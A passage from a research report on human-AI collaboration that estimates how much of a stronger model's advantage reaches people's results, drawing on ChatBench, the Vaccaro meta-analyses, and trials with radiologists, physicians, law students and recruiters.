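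The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. This fits the formula by Jahani and colleagues better than Kremer's. In the Jahani formula, an upgrade adds less for skilled users because they are already closer to the ceiling. Under Kremer's formula, a better model should help people most when they are good at their own part of the work. That formula assumes the person and the model do different steps, but a translation model supplies the skill that a weak translator lacks.

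### Two models and 396 test questions

A test with known right answers makes pass-through much easier to calculate. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models, to models alone, people alone, and people chatting with a model. The questions covered three levels of mathematics, conceptual physics and moral judgment. Each of the 650 people in the main study got one of two models from 2024, either GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's strongest at the time, or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

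Participants answered three questions alone and nine with the model. They received $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Chang and colleagues also randomly assigned them either to go straight to the model on those nine questions or to answer each one alone first.

When the models worked alone and could answer in their own words, GPT-4o was right 25 percentage points more often than Llama. Among people who went straight to the AI, the difference between those with GPT-4o and those with Llama was 9 points, so 36% of GPT-4o's advantage survived. Among people who answered before using the AI, the difference was 5 points, or 20% of the advantage. The rows for individual subjects in this table come from Chang and colleagues' published scores, which are rounded.

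| Subject | GPT-4o's lead when models work alone | Lead when people go straight to the AI | Lead when people answer first | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 11 | 6 | 0 | 55% / 0% |
| High school mathematics | 21 | 8 | 9 | 38% / 43% |
| College mathematics | 32 | 6 | 4 | 19% / 13% |
| Conceptual physics | 35 | 17 | 11 | 49% / 31% |
| Moral scenarios | 23 | 7 | 4 | 30% / 17% |
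| Average | 25 | 9 | 5 | 36% / 20% |

The standard errors for individual subjects are too large to rank the subjects. Even in the two averages, the lead has a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 points, so each pass-through figure could be about 20 percentage points too high or too low. Still, pass-through is below one half in all but one of the ten comparisons.

This shrinkage has two parts, as in Merali's result. GPT-4o averaged 85% alone, but people using it averaged 75%, so they lost 10 points of the strong model's score. Llama averaged 61% alone, and people who went straight to it averaged 67%, so they made up for some of its weakness. Only the first part is a loss in the ordinary sense. If people had kept all of GPT-4o's 85% and still reached 67% with Llama, pass-through would have been about 75%, even with none of GPT-4o's score lost.

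The two groups differed only when they used the weak model. With GPT-4o, people averaged 75% whether or not they answered first. With Llama, those who answered first averaged 70%, compared with 67% for those who didn't. Thinking about the question beforehand seems to have protected people from Llama's mistakes, which reduced the advantage of having GPT-4o. The lower pass-through was a good result here, because people did better with Llama and no worse with GPT-4o.

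A smaller difference between models may disappear. Chang and colleagues also included GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, in a pilot study with 100 people. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two models and left GPT-4o-mini out of the main study. With so few people, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

A model's standalone accuracy on a question was also a poor guide to how accurately people answered that question using the model. The correlation between the two was about 0.45, where 1 would mean a perfect match. If people had matched the model's accuracy, the correlation would have been around 0.9, even after allowing for the small number of answers per question.

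AI helped people overall. In the group that answered before chatting, 54% of wrong answers became right after the chat, and 10% of right answers became wrong. But people using GPT-4o still got some questions wrong that the model always answered correctly on its own. The model had given them the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, often because they had asked something different or left out information.

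Such failures were more likely because Chang and colleagues prevented people from copying and pasting the question. They did this because in real life the question would usually be in the person's head. If people had been able to paste in the question and accept the answer, they would have scored about as well as the model alone, and pass-through would have been close to 100%. The 20% and 36% therefore apply to questions that people have to put into words themselves. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary should keep more of a better model's advantage. But being able to paste is not always enough. Participants in at least one of Merali's non-agentic tasks were told to copy the data into a tool of their choice, and pass-through across the non-agentic tasks was still near zero.

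### The same people, counted again

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reached a similar result with existing data on 667 people. Their statistical model separately estimates how well each person solves problems alone and with AI, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23, a difference of only 6 points.

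A company blog post, *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), gives scores of 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama when the models work alone. On those figures, 6 points of the 32-point gap would remain when people work with the models, a pass-through of 19%.

Riedl and Weidmann probably reanalysed the *ChatBench* data, so their result should not count as independent confirmation. Chang and colleagues also tested the models by requiring a single-letter answer with no written reasoning. Averaged over all 396 questions, those scores are 71% and 39%, which exactly match the figures in the blog post.

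The letter-only scores are a poor baseline for a person using a chatbot, because a chatbot normally explains its answer and scores higher when it can. When the models can answer freely, GPT-4o gets 87% of the questions right and Llama gets 64%. With this 23-point gap as the baseline, the pass-through from Riedl and Weidmann's estimates rises to 6/23, or 26%.

The choice matters more for another claim in the blog post, that people with the weak model beat the strong model working alone. The post compares 78% for people using Llama with 71% for GPT-4o alone. Those people would be nine points behind if the post used GPT-4o's 87% instead.

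Riedl and Weidmann also find that solving problems alone and solving them with AI are separate abilities. People who were better at working out what someone else does and doesn't know got better results with AI, but not when working alone. People who were less able on their own gained the most from AI, as in Merali's translation experiment. A single pass-through figure is therefore an average over people who benefit by very different amounts from the same model.

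### Law students with GPT-4 and its successors

The best evidence that better models bring larger gains in quality comes from legal work, although it relies on comparing separate trials. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing which students had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but it improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

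The next trial used newer tools and found clear gains in quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that bases its answers on sources it looks up. Each of the 127 students, from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota, did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in random combinations (Michigan Law, 2025). Because the same students worked under all three conditions, differences in ability between them matter less.

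Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Schwarcz and colleagues say the gains in quality contrast markedly with the earlier research on GPT-4.

If that contrast is due to the models, a good part of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview reached the students' work. But it could also be due to differences in the tasks, students or graders, because the models were tested in separate trials and students weren't randomly assigned between them.

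The trial's comparison is randomised, but neither tool is a weaker version of the other. Work done with o1-preview had more analytical depth, while Vincent didn't add invented facts or cases. A grader who cares most about depth would prefer o1-preview, but a judge who has to rely on the citations might prefer Vincent.

A further trial, with about 100 law students, supports the trend. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% and that recent tools led to better work than earlier models. Neither report includes grades for the tools working alone on the same assignments, so the trials can't show whether the pass-through in legal work is, say, 30% or 90%.

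### Estimates of pass-through

Only the *ChatBench* data and Merali's 2025 experiment allow a calculation. *ChatBench* participants answered multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer that they could copy from the model, while Merali's participants wrote memos, which any edit could improve or worsen. The results are still compatible, since both 20% and 36% lie within the wide interval around Merali's estimate.

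In the table, a dash means that the published results give no figure for the models alone that could be compared with people's results.

| Study | Models | Outcome | Effect of the better model on people's results | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merali 2025 | 13 language models | Grade from 0 to 7, non-agentic tasks | −0.03 points per tenfold compute | −6% (about −80% to +65%) |
| Merali 2025 | 13 language models | Time taken, all tasks | 6% less per tenfold compute, not distinguishable from zero | – |
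| Merali 2024 | 13 language models | Grade for translations | +0.18 standard deviations per tenfold compute | – |
| Merali 2024 | 13 language models | Translation speed | 12.3% faster per tenfold compute | – |
| Chang and colleagues, straight to the AI | GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers | +9 points | 36% |
| Chang and colleagues, answering first | GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers | +5 points | 20% |
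| Riedl and Weidmann, probably the same data | GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers, adjusted for difficulty and ability | +6 points | 19% or 26%, depending on how the models answer alone |
| Choi and colleagues, then Schwarcz and colleagues | GPT-4, then o1-preview and Vincent AI | Quality of legal work | Slight gains with GPT-4, clear gains with the later tools, in separate trials | – |

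## Do people working with AI do better than the AI alone?

On average, people working with AI do worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI is better than they are, but better than people without AI. The hundreds of experiments that test a single AI can't measure how much of a better model's advantage survives when people work with it, but they show how much of an AI's ability people manage to use, and when.

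### The average over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were not chatbots, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes many as simple classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories.

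The automated update of October 2026 covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis, but Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern. The table gives both results as Hedges' g, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly older, non-generative | Generative only |
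| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 171 |

If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 2026 figures would mean that people scored about 11 points higher with AI than without it, but 7 points lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

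The sign of the synergy estimate is more certain than its size. The 171 effect sizes come from only 54 experiments, and removing the eight most unusual ones shrinks the estimate from −0.35 to −0.20. The method also biases the estimate slightly downward. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by luck, and that score becomes the baseline for the team.

Augmentation may also be overstated if researchers or journals left disappointing results unpublished. This can produce the pattern found in both analyses, where smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people alone. A standard correction in the 2026 update found no missing experiments, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this does not settle the matter.

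### Who is stronger alone

The averages combine two opposite results. In the 2024 data, teams did better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the results for bird pictures, where people alone did better than the AI, and for fake hotel reviews, where they did worse.

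Synergy also depended on the type of task. It was −0.27 when people had to choose among fixed options and +0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, although with only 34 effect sizes the interval for creative tasks runs from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference is possibly because creative work combines an idea, which the person may supply, with a lot of routine filling-in, which the AI can do.

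The 2026 update suggests a simpler reason, which is that teams may do relatively well at creation tasks only because the AI is not yet far ahead of people. Vaccaro and colleagues found that generative AI is clearly better than people at decision tasks but roughly level with them at creation tasks. If so, the teams' advantage at creation would disappear as models get better at writing and design.

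Dividing the work looks more promising than sharing every decision. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a clear effect. In the 2026 data, studies with some division of labour had more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). The evidence for synergy is weak, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many study characteristics without correcting for multiple tests, and about one test in twenty gives a p-value below 0.05 even when there is no real effect. Studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to divide.

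The two analyses have different findings on explanations. In the older studies, an AI that explained its answers helped people no more than one that didn't. In the newer studies, explanations were associated with larger augmentation. This might be because language models can explain an answer in ordinary words and respond to questions about it, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

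### Why these averages don't measure pass-through

AI improved enormously between the two sets of studies, while augmentation went from 0.64 to 0.53. This comparison could miss a benefit to people from better models, because researchers choose new tasks when they get new models. Suppose one team tests an old model on a task where people score 50 alone and 65 with it. Another team tests a new model on a harder task, where people score 40 alone and 55 with it. Augmentation is 15 points in both studies, but the new model might have raised people to 75 on the original task, where it wasn't tested.

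The rules for including studies differed as well, since the 2026 update did not require a score for the AI alone.

Comparisons within one analysis have a similar problem. Augmentation is larger when the AI is stronger than the person, but this doesn't by itself show that better models help more. The AI may be ahead because the participants are bad at the task, and people who start from a low score have more room to improve, whichever model they use.

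The averages give a rough estimate of how much of the AI's lead people capture when they work with it. In the 2024 experiments where the AI was stronger, people with AI were 0.74 standard deviations above people alone and 0.54 below the AI alone. The AI's total lead was therefore about 1.28 standard deviations, and people captured 58% of it. The estimate is rough because the size of a standard deviation varies from one comparison to the next.

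That share can differ greatly from the share of an upgrade that reaches people. In the invented example at the start of this report, people score 50 alone and 69 with the new model, which scores 80 by itself. They capture 19 points of the model's 30-point lead, or 63%, but only 20% of the new model's improvement over the old one. They had already made most of that 19-point gain with the old model.

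Vaccaro and colleagues note other limits of their update. More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work in English, and because peer review takes time, it includes few studies of the newest models.

AI agents also searched for and read the studies, and they may have missed some or copied numbers wrongly. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each step themselves, which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It also checked the data extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong figures.

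### When a team can beat both of its members

A team can do better than either member only if they make different mistakes and the team has some way to tell who is right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, turn this into a calculation for yes-or-no questions. If the person is wrong with probability e₁ and the AI with probability e₂, both are wrong with probability

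e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent, and higher the more they fall on the same cases. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one member is right whenever the two disagree. The team's accuracy is therefore

P(both right) + q × P(disagree),

where q is the share of disagreements that the team settles correctly.

The next table applies this to 100 invented cases, of which the person gets 70 right. The AI gets 80 right in the first two columns, and a new model gets 90 right in the last column. The middle column has a ρ of about 0.5.

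| | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes | Better AI, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 | 63 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 15 | 27 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Share of disagreements to settle correctly to match the AI | 63% | 75% | 79% |
| Team's score if it settles 75% correctly | 84.5 | 80 | 88.5 |

If the person and the AI make mistakes independently, a team that settles three quarters of its disagreements correctly beats the AI by 4.5 points. When their mistakes overlap, a team with that success rate only matches the AI, and even perfect judgment would gain it only the five cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong.

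The last column shows why synergy is hard to keep as models improve. The new model raises the AI's score by 10 points but the team's by only 4, a pass-through of 40%. The team now does worse than the AI alone. To keep its 4.5-point lead, the team would have to settle 93% of disagreements correctly instead of 75%. A person who sided with the AI every time would score 90, with a pass-through of 100%. People therefore have to trust the AI more as it improves, or get much better at spotting its remaining mistakes.

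Guo and colleagues study rules that use each team member's confidence to decide who is right. Such rules work if people and AIs are more confident when they are right, an ability Guo and colleagues call *metacognitive sensitivity*. They argue that confidence becomes less informative when mistakes overlap, because the members then tend to disagree on cases where both are unsure. They conclude that when the correlation between members' mistakes is above a certain level, no rule based on confidence can make the team better than its best member.

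They tested this on data from people and AI systems that had labelled the same images. Among 2,153 pairs below the critical correlation, combining the answers improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average. Among 1,847 pairs above it, the gain was 0.3 points, which chance could explain. Gains were also larger in pairs whose members differed more in metacognitive sensitivity.

Guo and colleagues' simple formula sets the critical correlation roughly equal to the members' accuracy. It holds only when both members are equally accurate and barely better than guessing, so it shouldn't be used for an AI that is right 90% of the time. The formula wasn't used for the counts in the table. They also warn that many language models sound almost equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

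The limit applies to choosing between two existing answers. In a conversation, the person and the AI may arrive at an answer that neither had at the start. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this possibility in its definition of teamwork. The two might then correctly answer even the six cases in the first column that both get wrong.

### Radiologists and a better-than-average machine

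Researchers can examine the two conditions for synergy separately in radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses.

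The AI was an image classifier from 2019, trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random patient with the condition as more likely to have it than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, which was higher than the scores of 78% of the radiologists.

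The radiologists knew things that the AI didn't. A statistical formula that optimally combined their assessments with the AI's predictions reached 0.88. Their mistakes differed enough from the AI's for the combination to do better than either alone, but the possible gain over the AI was small.

Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' assessments on average, although it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Their assessments improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability but got worse when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing clinical history, by contrast, brought their assessments 4% closer to the reference diagnoses. The radiologists took about 4% longer per patient when they had the AI's predictions.

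Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle which cases. If missing a diagnosis does little harm, the AI should decide almost everything alone. If it does great harm, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every X-ray unaided, the allocation with the fewest harmful errors would also save about $4.90 of their time per patient. Dividing the cases this way gets better results from the same AI than showing radiologists its advice on every case.

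Agarwal and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to generative AI. A radiologist can't ask a classifier why it gave a patient a 40% chance of having a condition.

### Physicians and patients with chatbots

A chatbot can answer such questions, but having one didn't help physicians much in the trial that produced the 74%, 76% and 92% scores mentioned earlier. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six difficult cases from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, and the others could use only their usual sources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

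In one trial, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by an estimated 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, so physicians with access gained about an eighth of that advantage. The interval is wide, so the true share could be about half, or nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that the trial did not test why the advantage was lost, so poor prompting and physicians' attachment to their own first diagnosis are only hypotheses.

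Part of the gap may be due to how Goh and colleagues measured standalone performance. They refined the prompt over several rounds and gave the model the complete case and the questions. Physicians had to work out what to ask, and only eight of the 50 used tools like GPT-4 every week. GPT-4 therefore scored 92% with an expert prompt, and a physician who typed in a quick question might have received a worse answer. The cases were also summaries that doctors had already prepared, so the 92% does not measure how well GPT-4 would examine a patient.

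Far more of the models' ability was lost when members of the public used them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

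Given the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group. The models chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Much of the information was lost when people worked with the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and 16 began with an incomplete account of the symptoms. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about two thirds of them wrong, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

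Bean and colleagues assigned the models at random, so their results are also weak evidence about pass-through. GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 when the models worked alone. Judging by the published test statistics, each group of users was within about two points of the control group. So GPT-4o's users were at most about four points ahead of Llama 3's, or a quarter of the gap between the models alone, before allowing for chance. That is consistent with the low figures from *ChatBench*.

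All these models are now old. GPT-4 was the best available when Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024. A newer model may prompt users for missing symptoms before answering, which would address one of the failures Bean and colleagues saw.

A trial from March 2026, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, had a much better result. Half of the 68 medical students could use a language model, and they put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the other half. In a case of a rare blood vessel inflammation, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, while none of the students without one were.

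That is an augmentation of 45 points. It may be due to a better model, but students also have more to gain than qualified physicians, and a correct diagnosis is easier to copy from a chatbot than a full written argument for and against three diagnoses. Only a trial that gave the same students an older and a newer model could separate these explanations.

### Chess

In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, former world chess champion Garry Kasparov describes an early match in which both players could consult a computer. He played Veselin Topalov in 1998, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. This time the match ended 3–3, because the computers had cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

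In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in directing the machines and checking one against another. They had a good way to tell which suggestion was right, and the chess programs of the time still made mistakes that people could spot.

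Engines have since become far stronger than any human player, and people add little to them. There must now be very few positions in which the person is right and the engine is wrong. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. This is weak evidence that people add little, because two nearly perfect sides should draw whether or not people contribute.

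Synergy in chess has therefore almost disappeared, while pass-through has stayed close to 100%. A player who copies every move from a better engine plays as well as that engine. Copying is easy because the engine gives a single move. Players also have no reason to doubt the move, since ratings from thousands of games show how much stronger the engine is. A physician using GPT-4 had no published rating of how well it handled that kind of case, and couldn't put its answer into the patient's file unchanged.

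### Novices in a biology laboratory

People can't complete physical work just by copying a model's answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with language models or with only the internet. The share who completed the whole series of lab tasks did not differ significantly between the groups (5.2% with the models, 6.6% without).

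Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect in either direction. It also tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has used 2026 models. A chatbot can't do laboratory work, so there is no AI-alone score for calculating synergy or pass-through. Its score on written biology questions measures how well it can advise, but the novices also needed the practical skill to follow the advice.

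## Where in the joint work is the gain lost?

Suppose a purchasing manager uses a chatbot to write a memo recommending one of three suppliers. A better model's advantage can shrink when the manager describes the situation, judges the recommendation, edits the text or decides how carefully to check the figures. It can also shrink when the company switches to a newer model a few months later, because the manager has to learn again where the model makes mistakes.

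### Asking

The manager knows that one supplier delivered late twice last year but doesn't mention it. However good the model is, it can't take the delays into account unless one of its questions prompts the manager to mention them. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, British adults who described symptoms to a chatbot also often left out facts.

Even people who can see exactly what they want may describe it badly. Virdi and Pu (2026), in *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation*, showed participants a simple web page layout made of empty boxes. Participants wrote instructions for Claude Opus 4.8 to rebuild it, looked at the result, and sent corrections until they were satisfied. In other sessions, a second AI model looked at the layout and wrote the instructions instead. Claude Opus 4.8 built the page in every session, so differences in the result came from the instructions.

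On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, people's sessions ended at 0.749 on average, and sessions in which Claude Opus 5 gave the instructions ended at about 0.930. People were nearly as good as the models at conveying which box goes inside or next to which. They were worse at conveying proportions, probably because someone can see that a box is wide without knowing that it is 2.4 times as wide as it is high.

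Corrections didn't close the gap. In 43 of 74 classified turns, people only adjusted boxes that were already there, and those turns produced 8.5% of their total improvement. Claude's instructions were more than three times as long as people's and covered about nine boxes at a time instead of three. When Virdi and Pu limited Claude to four boxes per instruction, it needed more turns but ended at about the same score. So working step by step probably wasn't what held people back.

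Only six people's sessions met the study's criteria, and each session lasted at most 20 minutes. Virdi and Pu fitted their score to people's preferences among layouts made from human instructions. Some of the AI-instructed layouts had better proportions than any of those, so the score is least certain where the gap is largest. The task is also unusual, because a designer with only a rough idea of a page doesn't need an exact copy, and one with a picture of the page could normally upload it. The study used only one builder, so it gives no pass-through figure, but a better builder could not have recovered measurements missing from its instructions.

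### Judging

The memo recommends a supplier the manager had ruled out. If the model is right, the manager has to recognise that its answer is better than their own. Accepting AI output more often than its quality warrants is called *over-reliance*, and accepting it less often is *under-reliance*. The same person can do both, for example by accepting a wrong figure and rejecting sound advice in the same memo.

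In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured under-reliance in an online experiment. Participants decided whether statements were true or false and could look things up. Sometimes they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
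| AI alone | about 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, people without its estimate otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, people with its estimate otherwise | 74.9% |

People would have done better by following the AI when it was confident, and its estimate hardly helped them when it was unsure. So nearly all the benefit of combining people and AI came from deciding whether a person or the AI should handle each statement.

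People gave too little weight to the AI almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own evidence, not because they distrusted the AI. Some of the same economists had blamed distrust of the AI in earlier work on radiologists. Publishing a model's accuracy may help people who underrate it, but it won't help someone who accepts that the model is usually right and is sure that this case is an exception.

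The experiment also suggests that a model that is more often justifiably certain should improve people's results, because their accuracy rose more and more steeply as the AI's estimates approached certainty. Agarwal and colleagues used this relationship to calculate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still leave some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the new model alone. The calculation assumes that people would react to a 95% estimate from the new model exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o.

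People may also reject advice they believe. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations if an evaluator could see how much they relied on them than if their reliance was hidden. A manager who worries about looking lazy might overrule a good memo for the same reason, and a better model would not remove that worry.

High stakes can make under-reliance worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions but only 51% for more serious ones. The paper also cites evidence of over-reliance, including a study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

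### Editing

An edit helps only if it replaces something worse. Suppose a memo makes 100 points, and an editor rewrites 30 of them without knowing which are right. Each rewritten point has a 70% chance of being right. If 60 of the draft's points were right, editing raises the number to 63. If a better model gets 90 right, editing lowers the number to 84. The better model's draft has 30 more correct points, but the edited memo has only 21 more, so pass-through is 70%. The improvement survives only in the 70 points the editor left alone. Merali's participants, who lowered the grades of strong drafts, did much worse than this editor.

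Overruling a recommendation is the simplest kind of edit and easy to score. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job. They only had to decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters no AI or one of three AI tools, told those with a tool how accurate it was, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

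The table follows from Dell'Acqua's regression results, which cover the last 32 applications and leave out recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, correct | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Recruiters, correct | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| AI recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

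With the stronger AI, recruiters' changes lowered accuracy by almost 11 points overall. Jason Collins (2024) concluded in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?* that the firm should remove recruiters from a simple prediction task like this one.

The recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, but they still overruled it about 15% of the time and were wrong whenever they did. Recruiters who said they had experience with AI advice gained 8 points from it, compared with 14 for the others.

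Pass-through was −1/10, or −10%, between the weaker and the stronger AI, though judging by the published p-value, the true figure could be anywhere from about −40% to +20%. Between the stronger and the perfect AI, pass-through was 10.4/15, or about 70%. These tools were prediction programs, not chatbots, but the low figure is similar to those from *ChatBench* and Merali's 2025 experiment.

The recruiters knew nothing about the applicants beyond what was in the files. The purchasing manager, however, knows about the late deliveries, and could add them to the memo to make up for their omission from the request. Editing is therefore most useful when people add facts the model never had, and most harmful when they override its judgement on the same evidence.

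### Effort

Dell'Acqua designed his experiment to test a different idea, that people check less when the AI is better. In his model, a worker can follow the AI without effort, or make the effort to check and always get the answer right. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the worker and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. If the AI is right 70% of the time, following it is worth 0.7 and checking is worth 0.8, so the worker checks. If a better AI is right 90% of the time, following it is worth 0.9, so the worker stops checking. The worker is better off, but the finished work is now right only 90% of the time instead of always.

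Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the stronger AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. The difference in the accuracy of their decisions is one point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer on a 10-point score that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the calculation).

The result for time is firmer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds less on each application with the stronger AI than with the weaker one. But those with the stronger AI spent almost as long as recruiters without any AI, so it did not simply make them stop paying attention. The weaker AI made people work longer than they would have alone. Most of this extra effort was wasted, since they ended up about as accurate as the AI itself.

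Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He also points out that recruiters with the stronger tool read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the weaker tool read that it had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected the recruiters more than the difference between 85% and 75%. If so, a more cautious description could keep people alert without any downside.

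The fact-checking experiment found a smaller change in effort. Participants used outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw the AI's estimate and for 69% when they didn't. This drop in effort reduced their accuracy only slightly, and the AI's information more than made up for it. Over-reliance can still do serious harm in a single case. In 2023, a US federal court punished a lawyer who had submitted AI-generated citations with invented quotations.

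An employer can try to pay workers to stay vigilant, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox (*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton).

An invented example shows how it can arise. Checking a memo takes the manager $1 worth of effort and catches every error. The firm can't see whether the manager checked, only whether the finished memo turns out right, so it pays a bonus for each correct memo.

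| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Memos with an error | 10% | 1% |
| Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile | $10 | $100 |
| Expected loss per unchecked memo, at $5,000 per error | $500 | $50 |
| Firm's best choice | Pay for checking | Don't pay |
| Cost to the firm per memo | $10 | $50 |

With the new AI, checking raises the manager's chance of a bonus by only one percentage point, so the bonus must be 100 times the cost of the effort. The firm would have to pay that bonus on every memo, so it prefers to accept the occasional error. Its costs rise fivefold even though the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting the better tool, rely on it entirely or choose a less reliable one.

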